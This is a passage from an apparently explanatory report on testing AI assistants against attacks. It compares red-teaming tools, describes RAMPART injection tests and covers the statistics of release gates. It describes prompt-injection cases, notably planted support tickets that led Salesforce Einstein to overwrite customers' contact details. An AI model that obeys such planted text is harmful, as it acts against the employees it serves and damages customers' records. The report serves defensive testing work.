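|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Microsoft | NVIDIA | OpenAI, since 2026 |
| Design | A toolkit from which testers assemble datasets, converters, attack strategies and scorers | A scanner that sends ready-made probes and checks each response with a matching detector | A configuration file that lists the target, the tests and the conditions for passing |
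| State in December 2026 | Version 1.2.1, with a command-line scanner and a graphical interface as well as the programming framework | Version 0.18.0, with more than 190 probes | Still open source, and OpenAI's recommended replacement for its own Evals product |
| Most natural use | Custom attacks on one product, including long conversations | A quick, broad check for known weaknesses | Tests that run whenever the application's code changes |

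PyRIT is the closest to fuzzai. Its converters do the same job as mutators, and Salesforce noticed the resemblance when PyRIT came out. Microsoft (2024) built it because Counterfit, its earlier tool for attacking conventional machine-learning systems, didn't suit generative AI. Version 1.0.0 came out in July 2026 with some techniques borrowed from garak, according to *PyRIT Assess*, an appraisal by the consultancy Rubinlake. The new version also renamed core parts of the toolkit and changed how it stores conversations, so teams with older scripts and results have to convert them.

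PyRIT is weak at testing an agent's actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that the toolkit has no built-in representation of an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. For instance, a tester can tell the model in a prompt that it has lost its administrator rights, but this doesn't test whether the application enforces the change. The evaluation came out shortly before version 1.0.0, so some of its criticisms may be out of date. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the project's current page, says the toolkit can reach complete applications over the web or by operating a browser. For the call summariser, though, the tester would still need to write a check of the refunds queue, because a conversation log can't show whether a task appeared there.

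Garak requires less preparation. By default it runs all of its active probes, sending each prompt five times because a model can answer differently each time. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* also describes "buffs", which encode, paraphrase or translate prompts before garak sends them. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, has included a test harness based on garak as a preview feature in its product. A garak scan is a sensible way to spend the first hour of testing, but its probes aren't written for a particular product's tasks, such as refunds.

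OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo and integrate the company's technology into Frontier, a platform where businesses build and run agents. According to the project's page, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and keeps its open-source licence. In June, OpenAI told users of Evals to move their tests to Promptfoo and warned them to check any automated grader they recreated before relying on it to detect regressions.

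Many businesses therefore test OpenAI's models with a tool that OpenAI owns, and Microsoft's assistants with PyRIT, which Microsoft owns. Because the code is public, outsiders can at least see which attacks a tool includes and notice if one that is awkward for its owner is removed.

Some people think all three demand too much of the tester. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) argues that testers spend more time assembling attacks than probing products. Their company, Dreadnode, offers an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language and chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt. In their case study, about 85% of the agent's attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded, without any human-written code. But Llama Scout was tested without customer records or business tools, and somebody testing the summariser would still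 have to think of the refund.

ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, uses an outside library, Promptfoo, to test its systems continuously for more than 50 types of vulnerability, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. Several of the tests clearly fit its business, such as those that check whether a caller can push an agent into a legal or commercial commitment it has no authority to make, or whether personal data leaks from one customer's session into another's. ASAPP tracks the attack success rate for each model update, but the announcement doesn't give the rates or explain how far ASAPP adapts the tests to each client's records and procedures.

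### What sharing gains

The main benefit of a shared library is that other teams can use what one team discovers. Prompts from the Salesforce hackathon, which a team working alone would have used once, went into safety training for several xGen models, improved the injection detector and led to new research into leaked system prompts.

A shared library can hold descriptions of attack techniques instead of finished attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model sort successful attacks from the contest's second round into twelve families, such as impersonating someone in authority or forging a summary. A model then used the families to write 500 new attacks, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The model didn't revise attacks that failed. Those success rates are low, but the attacks took little work to produce and didn't copy any contestant's words. For a product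 team, a description of a technique may be more useful than many examples of it, because it's easier to fit to a new product.

Sharing also makes results comparable, provided that nobody changes the tests unannounced. Salesforce recommends letting many teams read the stored data but few edit it. Each item should have its own identifier and a record of its source, age and purpose. A manager can then tell whether version 8 of an assistant did better than version 7 on the same attacks. Even with a shared library, comparing the summariser with a sales assistant is much less meaningful, because different things are at risk in each.

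### What sharing costs

A library of stored attacks becomes less useful over time. In the second round of the email contest, the organisers blocked close copies of attacks from the first. An updated version of Microsoft's text classifier detected 68% of the first-round attacks that had triggered the email tool, but only 49% of those from the second round. The rounds were a few months apart, so a team that had tested the classifier on a library from February would have been overestimating it by April. Attackers also revise their attacks in response to a defence, which testing with a fixed library doesn't capture.

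Deleting old attacks isn't always safe either. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that small models often can't read text in unusual encodings, so attacks hidden that way aren't worth trying on them. Larger models can read such text, so an attack that a team discarded as harmless could start working after a model upgrade. It would make sense to retry retired attacks whenever the model changes.

A common library can also cause every team to miss the same failures. If its seeds all come from people typing into a chat box, no team that depends on it will test a hostile phone call. Salesforce noted that some privacy failures appear only when an agent retrieves data from a database, so a library whose tests check only the final answer would miss them in every product. Teams that each wrote their own tests would do worse on average, but they'd be less likely to all overlook the same thing. A reasonable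 compromise is to reserve part of each test for attacks that the product team invents without consulting the library, and to add the successful ones to the library afterwards.

Using the same library to train and test a detector, as Salesforce did with its injection detector, can inflate the results. If the training and test prompts were rewordings of the same seeds, some of the 27% gain in recall may come from the detector learning how fuzzai rewords prompts. Salesforce used a variety of test sets and compared the detector with other companies' products, which would reduce the problem, but it doesn't say whether it kept whole families of attacks out of training.

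Splitting the prompts at random wouldn't be enough, because near-copies would end up in both sets. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend dividing their collection by team and by contest round, so that one person's variations on an idea stay together. With a library like fuzzai, engineers could hold back some seeds with all their variants, and perhaps one or two mutators.

This kind of familiarity may partly explain another result from the contest's collection. Fewer than 5% of attacks from earlier benchmarks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, but 32% of the contest attacks did. Abdelnabi and colleagues think defences have become too closely fitted to the small sets of template attacks in those benchmarks. The contest attacks may also have been better, because people wrote them to compete for money. In either case, a vendor choosing a defence should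 give more weight to the higher figure.

The last danger is that the attacks leak. After two similar contests, one group of organisers released no attacks and the other released only a lower-quality subset. The email contest's organisers published everything and argued that the defensive value was worth the risk. The second round gave their argument some support, because nobody defeated GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were working together.

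They couldn't publish Microsoft's classifier, so they released its results for every submission. This lets other researchers check the findings, but it also lets an attacker pick out the prompts the classifier missed. In a vendor's own library, records of test results may likewise be more dangerous than the attacks themselves. Most injection techniques are already public, but a list of the ones that still work against a particular product shows an attacker how to break into it. The stored responses may also contain data leaked during the tests.

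Wide access makes a library useful but also makes a leak more likely, so a vendor could restrict some of its contents more than others. Every product team needs the techniques, seeds and mutators. Only the team that owns a product, the specialists who test it and the people who fix it need to know which attacks currently succeed against it.

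## How does a red-team finding become a test that can stop a release?

A red-team report describes what happened to one version of an assistant. To stop a later release, engineers need a case they can rerun, a clear statement of what the assistant should do, and a rule for what happens when it doesn't. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides this work into exploration and consolidation. During exploration, people or attack programs search for ways to make the assistant break a rule on safety, privacy or scope. The successful attacks are sorted, and some are turned into reproducible cases. During consolidation, engineers add those cases to the permanent test suites.

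Zhou's example is a help assistant in software for clinical research. Its regression tests would run whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval method changed, and after any major update to the documents it reads. Engineers check whether the new version breaks a constraint that the old one met, for instance by revealing a patient's identifier. They can't rely on comparing the new text with the old, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

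*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives similar advice and says every deployment should pass the full suite. It also recommends recording an agent's tool calls and its memory reads and writes during red-team sessions. An engineer who receives only a screenshot of a bad answer may not be able to reproduce it, because the screenshot doesn't show which document carried the hostile instruction.

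The expectation is often the hardest part of a test to write. A program can check "The customer's contact address stays the same unless the employee asks to change it", but "The assistant should resist manipulation" is too vague to pass or fail. Zhou adds that organisations need to decide which results block a release and which lead to further review, since even well-designed tests may otherwise have no effect.

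### How a RAMPART test works

Microsoft released RAMPART, its tool for writing such tests, as open source in May 2026. RAMPART uses PyRIT's attack techniques but is meant for engineers still building a product, whereas PyRIT is mainly for security researchers examining a finished one, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*. Engineers write the tests in pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs, and the release pipeline can run them on every code change and block the change if they fail.

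The product team first writes an adapter, a small program that connects RAMPART to the assistant. According to Microsoft's *Overview*, the team also supplies access to the product's data sources and the harmless requests that start each test, while RAMPART runs the conversation, evaluates the outcome and reports it.

Microsoft's *XPIA*, named after the company's term for indirect injection, "cross-prompt injection attack", describes how one test proceeds:

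1. RAMPART plants hostile content somewhere the assistant reads, such as an inbox or a document store.
2. It waits for the application to index the content.
3. It sends a harmless request that should make the assistant fetch the content.
4. It checks each turn of the conversation for the forbidden result and stops if it finds one.
5. It removes the planted content, even if the test has crashed.

The check can look for a tool call with particular arguments, a piece of text in the answer, or a side effect, such as a request to an outside server. Engineers can combine these checks. If any turn shows the forbidden result, the whole test counts as unsafe, according to Microsoft's *Attacks*. RAMPART also supports tests of desirable behaviour, called probes, which pass if the check finds the specified result.

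How much a test can detect depends on the adapter. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* distinguishes adapters that report tool calls and side effects, those that report only tool calls, and those that capture only the assistant's text. A text-only adapter would miss an assistant altering a record while it summarised a ticket. If such an adapter reports no tool calls, RAMPART changes a "safe" verdict to "undetermined". But if an adapter is supposed to report tool calls and an engineer forgot to include one of the tools, the test would still return "safe" even if the assistant had used that tool to do harm.

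Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, told IT Brew that a model may refuse an attack twice and comply the third time. RAMPART can therefore repeat each test, and by default every run must be safe. Engineers can set a lower threshold, and Microsoft's announcement gives the example of an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That threshold would be lax for a tool that can overwrite customer records, since an attacker can submit the same ticket again.

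The documentation is also inconsistent about thresholds. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* says that any unsafe repetition fails the whole group, but also that a group with an 80% threshold passes if 80% of its repetitions are safe. A team should check which rule its installed version follows before using the tool as a release gate. The tool is still young, and its download page, Microsoft's *RAMPART*, lists only version 0.1.0.

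Microsoft wants engineers, rather than the red team, to write and run these tests and to treat failures like any other bug. An engineer who gives the assistant a new tool can then add the matching safety test in the same code change. But the engineers who own a test can weaken it to meet a deadline. A sensible precaution would be to require the red team's approval before anyone deletes a test based on its findings or lowers the threshold for passing it.

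RAMPART's coverage is most mature for indirect injection, the only ready-made attack in its documentation. Engineers can label a test as covering memory poisoning or hallucination, but they have to design more of the test themselves.

### A poisoned support ticket

Many companies let the public create support tickets by email or through a web form, so a stranger can put text into the customer database without logging in. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes how the security firm's researchers used this route to attack Salesforce Einstein. Salesforce had tried to prevent indirect injection by displaying database results on the screen without having the model read them first. But the results stayed in the conversation, and the model read them when an employee asked a follow-up question.

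The model received only each ticket's subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters, so the researchers spread their instructions over four tickets. When an employee asked Einstein to list the open tickets and say what the first one was about, it overwrote customers' contact details. The screen showed only three of the retrieved tickets, so the malicious ones could stay hidden. The attack worked only if a Salesforce customer's administrator had added an optional tool for updating contacts.

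Salesforce told the researchers that its engineers already knew about the problem, but gave no date for a fix. The attack still worked when Zenity Labs published its account. Zenity reported related attacks on other assistants, including Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated a similar attack through Atlassian's service-desk product, Jira Service Management. A stranger's ticket gained the privileges of the employee whose assistant processed it.

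Suppose a red team finds a simpler version of this fault in another service-desk assistant. A stranger submits one ticket, and an employee asks the assistant about it, which then changes a customer's contact address to one the stranger chose. An engineer could turn the report into the following test.

| Part of the test | In this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | An invented customer with a known address, and an assistant that can update it | The attack can't succeed without the update tool |
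| Planted content | A hostile ticket, submitted through the public form | The ticket passes through the same filters as a real one |
| Proof of reading | A harmless detail in the ticket that should appear in the assistant's summary | A pass means little if the assistant never fetched the ticket |
| Trigger | The employee asks for the open tickets, then what the first one is about | The follow-up question sets off the attack |
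| Forbidden result | The customer's address changes | This is the harm in the report |
| Harmless counterpart | The employee asks for a new address, and the assistant saves it | A fix shouldn't disable legitimate updates |

The engineer should run the test on the vulnerable version before fixing anything. If it passes there, it doesn't reproduce the red team's finding.

The proof of reading guards against a problem seen in an experiment in Maiorano's *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026). One simulated assistant limited how many requests it would accept but had no protection against leaking sensitive data. The limit stopped the attack sequence before the stage that would have caused a leak, so the scanner reported no leaks. Similarly, the ticket test could pass because a slow search index kept the assistant from reading the ticket.

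The team also has to decide which result counts as a failure. The assistant might try to change the address, but the application might stop and ask the employee to confirm. If any attempted update fails the test, a fix that relies on confirmation will fail too. If the test checks only whether the customer's record changed, it will pass even though the model still follows strangers' instructions. A reasonable rule is to block the release when the record changes and log attempted updates as a warning.

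### When a fix blocks only the wording

The quickest fix would be to filter tickets by their wording. If the hostile ticket claims to announce a new company policy, an engineer could block tickets containing the phrase "new company policy". The stored test would pass and the release could go ahead, but a stranger could still change customers' records by wording the ticket differently.

Maiorano measured this effect with a filter that refused any request matching one of eight patterns. On the fixed test set, the filter eliminated every successful jailbreak and system-prompt leak. Maiorano then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write five variants of each of 60 attack templates, keeping the aim but avoiding the original trigger words. On these variants, the filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for system-prompt leaks.

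Limits on request rates and output length worked as well against the variants as against the originals, which was almost certain because these limits don't depend on wording. Most of the targets were small programs that imitated an assistant, so a commercial product might show a larger or smaller drop, but the block rates were the same when a real model was behind the filter.

Microsoft tests its own fixes on variants too. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Siva Kumar said that after receiving a vulnerability report, the company's incident responders used RAMPART to generate 100 variants, tried them all, applied fixes and tested again. The work took hours instead of weeks, though CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents* estimates the manual effort at about a week. Neither article gives the number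 of variants that worked before or after the fixes.

Even 100 rewordings might all arrive in the same field of the same form, so the ticket test should also include variants that split the instructions across several tickets, put them in the sender's name field, or target another tool, such as one that changes bank details. These variants all exploit the same weakness, which is that a stranger's text can cause a change the employee didn't request.

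A better fix would be for the application to show the employee the old and new addresses side by side and require confirmation before saving the change. This defence would be deterministic, so the ticket's wording wouldn't matter. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in application code stopped all leaks across 15,000 attacks. Those attacks tried to extract secrets, so the result doesn't transfer directly to record changes. Confirmation could also fail, because a busy employee may approve the change without reading it.

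### One gate over 38 runs

Few detailed accounts exist of release gates in regular use. The fullest is *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, March 2026), which covers four weeks of development of a marketing-analytics assistant before its launch. Each time developers merged code into the main branch, the pipeline tested the assistant in a staging environment. Over 38 runs and more than 20 internal releases, the main suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. Some were drawn from employees' own use of the assistant, while others tested how it handled questions about nonexistent features, injections and attempts to extract personal data.

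The gate used five measures. It promoted a version that met every target and rolled back any version that scored below 70% of a target. It marked any other version "hold" and left the decision to the engineers.

| Measure | Target | Rollback line | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success: scenarios completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation: research conversations in which the assistant kept track of earlier turns | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% |
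| Response time: the time within which 95% of answers arrived | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety: safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage: answers requiring retrieval that cited a source | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50–100% |

The rollback threshold for response time is unclear because the published pseudocode applies the same "below 70%" rule to every measure. Taken literally, it would reject any version that responded in less than 10.5 seconds. The real gate promoted several such versions, so it must have worked differently.

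The gate promoted 36 versions, rolled back two and held none. It rolled back both because only 50% of the answers that needed a source had one, below the 80% target. The figure was 100% by the third run. Conventional software tests alone would have let both versions through, according to Maiorano, so the gate caught a fault that users would have noticed.

But the rollbacks were the first two runs. They show that the gate could find a fault that was already there when testing began. It approved every run after that, so we have no example of it catching a fault that a later change introduced.

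Maiorano also recalculated the decisions with some measures removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted both faulty versions. Removing the safety measure changed no decision. This comparison shows which measure caused the rollbacks. It can't show whether the gate missed other serious faults, because it counts a version as a severe failure only if the full gate rejected it.

The safety scores are also odd because they changed only when the test suite did. All nine runs with 59 scenarios and all nine with 86 scored 97%, and all eight with 106 scored 96%. One would expect some variation from a system whose answers differ between runs. Perhaps the same few tests failed every time, or a fixed guardrail decided most of the results. Either way, the study gives little evidence that the score would fall if the assistant became less safe.

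Maiorano separately recalculated safety using only the adversarial tests, which implies that the gate's own score included other tests. Mixing the two can hide serious failures. Suppose 20 of 133 scenarios are attacks and five of them succeed. If every other scenario passes, the combined score is:

128 ÷ 133 ≈ 96%

The version would meet the 95% target even though a quarter of the attacks worked.

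A safety score of 70% wouldn't have forced a rollback either, because the rollback threshold was 66.5%. The gate would have put the version on hold for engineers to examine. But a gate meant to stop known attacks needs a stricter rule, because the assistant in the ticket example could fail the ticket test every time and still score above 99% on a suite of 133 scenarios. Each test for a serious fault the team has already fixed should be able to block the release, whatever the average score.

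The growth of the suite makes the trend in task success hard to interpret. Maiorano attributes the overall decline in the success rate to harder tests, and argues that the rate should have stayed level or risen if the developers had been writing scenarios to suit the assistant. But within each version of the main suite, the rate usually rose. It went from 94.2% to 98.8% with 86 scenarios, from 95.5% to 100% with 88, and from 93.4% to 99.1% with 106, and fell again whenever the developers added more. The assistant may have been improving, or the developers may have been fitting it to the tests they could see. Testing it on scenarios the developers never saw would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

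The gate was at least quick enough to run on every merge. A typical run took just under seven minutes, and each additional scenario added about six seconds. Repeating all 133 scenarios ten times, as a RAMPART user might, would take more than two hours if the tests ran one after another:

133 × 10 × 6 seconds = 7,980 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

A team might therefore repeat only its most serious tests on every change and leave the rest for a nightly run.

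### Did people agree with the gate?

Maiorano compared the gate's verdicts on 60 individual responses with those of two people and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of these responses, 40 had passed the automated checks and 20 had failed, and the evaluators didn't know which were which. The model judge's verdicts compare with the gate's as follows.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
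| Gate passed | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| Gate failed | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 16 | 60 |

They agreed on 38 of the 60 responses, or 63.3%. That sounds better than it is, because both accepted most responses and would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here the gate passed 40 of 60 and the judge accepted 44 of 60, so chance alone would produce agreement in 57.8% of cases:

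(40/60 × 44/60) + (20/60 × 16/60) = 57.8%

Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

(63.3 − 57.8) ÷ (100 − 57.8) ≈ 0.13

The two people did little better, with kappas of 0.17 and 0 against the gate. The figures imply that the second person accepted 90% of the responses the gate had passed and 90% of those it had failed. The two people agreed more with each other, with a kappa of 0.36.

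Maiorano argues that low agreement is natural because the gate and the judge examine different things. Of the 20 responses that failed the gate, 16 were slow and four had faults in routing or in extracting the measurements. A reader of the text couldn't see these problems, which explains why the judge accepted 13 of these responses. The nine responses that passed the gate but failed the judge are more worrying. They included cut-off answers and invented product features, and they made up more than a fifth of the responses the gate had passed. A gate with these checks would benefit from a separate review of what the assistant wrote.

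None of the 20 failures in the sample was a safety failure, so the comparison doesn't show whether people and the gate would count the same attacks as successful. That agreement matters most if the gate is meant to stop successful attacks.

Maiorano acknowledges that the study covers one system over a short period and that questions written by the development team may introduce bias. The study also has a single author, and the assistant had no outside customers yet. Maiorano reports that no promoted version was later rolled back, but all those decisions were made using the same gate. The study can't show whether the gate would have reduced failures after launch.

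### Gates tested on deliberate faults

Another way to evaluate a gate is to break the assistant deliberately and check whether the gate blocks the release. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, did this with a tool that sends support tickets to the right department. One altered prompt left out important safety constraints, and another biased where tickets went. Maiorano tested each prompt on 60 tickets from a customer-support dataset and 60 from an IT dataset. The gate rejected both prompts on both datasets.

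Removing the constraints was easy to detect because the share of responses that complied with policy fell from over 90% to zero. The biased prompt lowered compliance on the IT tickets by only about two percentage points, but the gate still rejected it. With an unaltered prompt, compliance had varied by 2.5 points between runs on the same dataset, so a gate that sensitive might also reject harmless changes. The study doesn't report how often that would happen.

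*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a gate that would deploy a version that passes, block one that fails, and require manual review if the evidence is inconclusive, as in these borderline results, or if the tests covered too little of the assistant's behaviour. The coverage requirement could also help catch tests that pass only because they never reached the relevant part of the product.

Maiorano's ticket-routing results also include a more realistic fault. A revised prompt, intended as an improvement, made the tool faster on both datasets but lowered average policy compliance from about 97% to 89% on customer-support tickets and from about 96% to 88% on IT tickets. The drop on support tickets was as large as the one caused by the deliberately biased prompt. The study reports gate decisions only for the sabotaged prompts, so it doesn't show whether the gate would have stopped this one.

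## How many test runs does a release decision need?

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so an assistant that ignores a hostile ticket in one run may obey it in the next. One pass is therefore weak evidence, because an assistant that obeys the ticket 30% of the time will pass a single test 70% of the time.

Engineers can lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, but even zero doesn't make an agent repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two agent programs on 500 programming tasks, ten times at each of two temperature settings. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which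 then grow. On one task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

One of the agents solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. These were programming tasks, not attacks, but an office assistant that reads mail and calls tools also works in many steps, so small differences can grow in the same way.

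### What a clean set of runs rules out

Suppose an assistant resists an attack in all of 60 independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

At a failure rate of 5%, this comes to 4.6%, so 60 clean runs would be unusual but possible. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean result falls to exactly 5%. For n clean runs, it is:

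upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The table gives the bound for several sizes of test, with running times based on the six seconds per test in Maiorano's 38-run study.

| Runs, all safe | Failure rate still possible (95% bound) | Time in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 minute |
| 60 | 5% | 6 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 30 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 hours |

Each tenfold improvement in the bound takes ten times as many runs.

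Many evaluation reports base their error bars on the textbook standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). This is zero when no run fails, so the report would show a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval instead. For 60 clean runs, both have an upper limit of about 6%. This is slightly higher than the 5% above because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the error on each side.

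### What an 80% rule lets through

Under the 80% threshold in Microsoft's RAMPART example, an assistant tested ten times must be safe in at least eight runs. If it fails each run with probability p, its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸

The three terms are the chances of no failures, one failure and two failures.

| True failure rate | Passes "8 of 10" | Passes "80 of 100" | Passes "10 of 10" |
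|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 93% | Over 99% | 35% |
| 20% | 68% | 56% | 11% |
| 30% | 38% | 2% | 3% |

An assistant that fails 30% of the time clearly breaks the policy but still passes the gate 38% of the time. One that fails 10% of the time complies, but the gate rejects it 7% of the time. A hundred runs would nearly eliminate both errors, so the second assistant would pass almost every time. A team that wants to block it needs a stricter threshold, because the policy permits a 10% failure rate.

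### When the attacker can try again

An attack that works once in 100 tries may look like a minor problem. But anyone can submit a support ticket again, and the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes K = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better.

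Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that researchers often compare success rates based on different numbers of tries. In one published comparison, the new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and the older method had one. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of an attacker's apparent skill may therefore come from repeated tries.

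An average success rate can't show how much repeating the attacks will help an attacker. Suppose 100 attacks have an average success rate of 1%. If one attack always works and the other 99 never do, repeating them changes nothing, and the assistant needs one repair. If every attack works 1% of the time, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 rounds, and the assistant has a general weakness. Testers can distinguish these cases only if they record a separate rate for each attack.

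Real results probably fall between these extremes. In tests by the US AI Safety Institute, repeating attacks on an agent raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, just two tries would have raised the rate to about 82%, so some attacks must have worked nearly every time and others hardly ever.

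### Telling a worse version from bad luck

A release decision often depends on whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version fails 2% of the time and the new one 5%. In 60 runs of each, the team would expect about one failure from the old version and three from the new. Chance could easily produce or reverse a difference that small.

To plan a larger test, the team chooses two error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing a real change of the expected size (the power). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of runs per version is:

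n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

A slightly more exact formula gives about 590 runs for each version. At six seconds a run, they take about an hour if done one after another. The team can reuse the old version's results if the tests and the judge haven't changed.

Detecting a smaller change takes many more runs because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a larger change can still be expensive. *AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 for a suite of 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 for each run of a complex agent on a leading model, a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. That is probably too high for most office assistants. The 7,605 runs in the study's own experiments cost $227, about three cents each.

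Teams can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. It compares two possible failure rates, say an acceptable 2% and an unacceptable 5%, and keeps a running ratio of how well each explains the results:

- The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5.
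- Each safe run multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.97.
- If the ratio reaches 16, the gate blocks the version. If it falls to 0.21, the gate passes it.

These limits correspond to a 5% chance of blocking an acceptable version and a 20% chance of passing an unacceptable one. Four failures in a row would block the version, and 51 safe runs in a row would pass it. On average, the test would stop after about 115 runs, compared with about 190 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. In *AgentAssay*'s experiments, the method cut the number of runs by 78%.

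The team must set the limits beforehand, because an engineer who stops an ordinary test as soon as the result looks good will pass too many bad versions.

### Fifteen variants of one attack

All these formulas assume independent runs, but variants of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. The test plan for the call summariser had 20 seeds with 15 variants each, 300 calls in all. If the summariser resists all 300, the formula for clean runs gives an upper bound of 1%. But if it resists one dictated refund, it will probably resist fourteen rewordings, so the later variants add less evidence than the first.

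Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If each group has m members and the correlation between results in the same group is r, then:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 calls are equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 8%. If the variants of each seed always gave the same result, the calls would be equivalent to only 20, and the bound would be 14%. When nothing fails, the correlation can't be estimated from the results, so a cautious team should count seeds rather than calls.

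Repeating the same test has a similar limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a first run (2026) in which one configuration scored 0.054 higher than another over five tasks. A lead of 0.300 on a single task accounted for the whole difference. The author then ran each task three times per configuration but counted the 15 runs as only five independent observations, because repeating the same five tasks gives little information about performance on other tasks.

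NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same tests makes sense for regression testing, which measures performance on the fixed set. But if a team wants to show that the assistant resists hostile tickets in general and has time for 300 more runs, it would learn more from new attacks than from repeats, because the claim is about the wider population.

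### When the judge makes mistakes

Extra runs don't correct a judge that mislabels the results. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it correctly passes. The measured failure rate combines real failures with false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate by rearranging this equation, a method that dates from 1978:

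true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the measured failure rate is 6%:

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.2%

In 10,000 runs, about 118 responses would be real failures, and the judge would flag 106 of them. It would also flag 494 of the 9,882 safe responses, so more than four-fifths of its 600 flags would be false. Even a perfectly safe assistant would have a measured failure rate of about 5%, so it would fail a release requirement of less than 5% about half the time.

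The correction depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. In this example, the true rate would be zero if specificity were 94% instead of 95%, and 2.3% if it were 96%. To estimate specificity, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled. With 200 safe responses in the sample, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from zero to nearly 5%, however many test runs the team added. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled safe responses. When failures are rare, most of the labelling should therefore be of safe responses.

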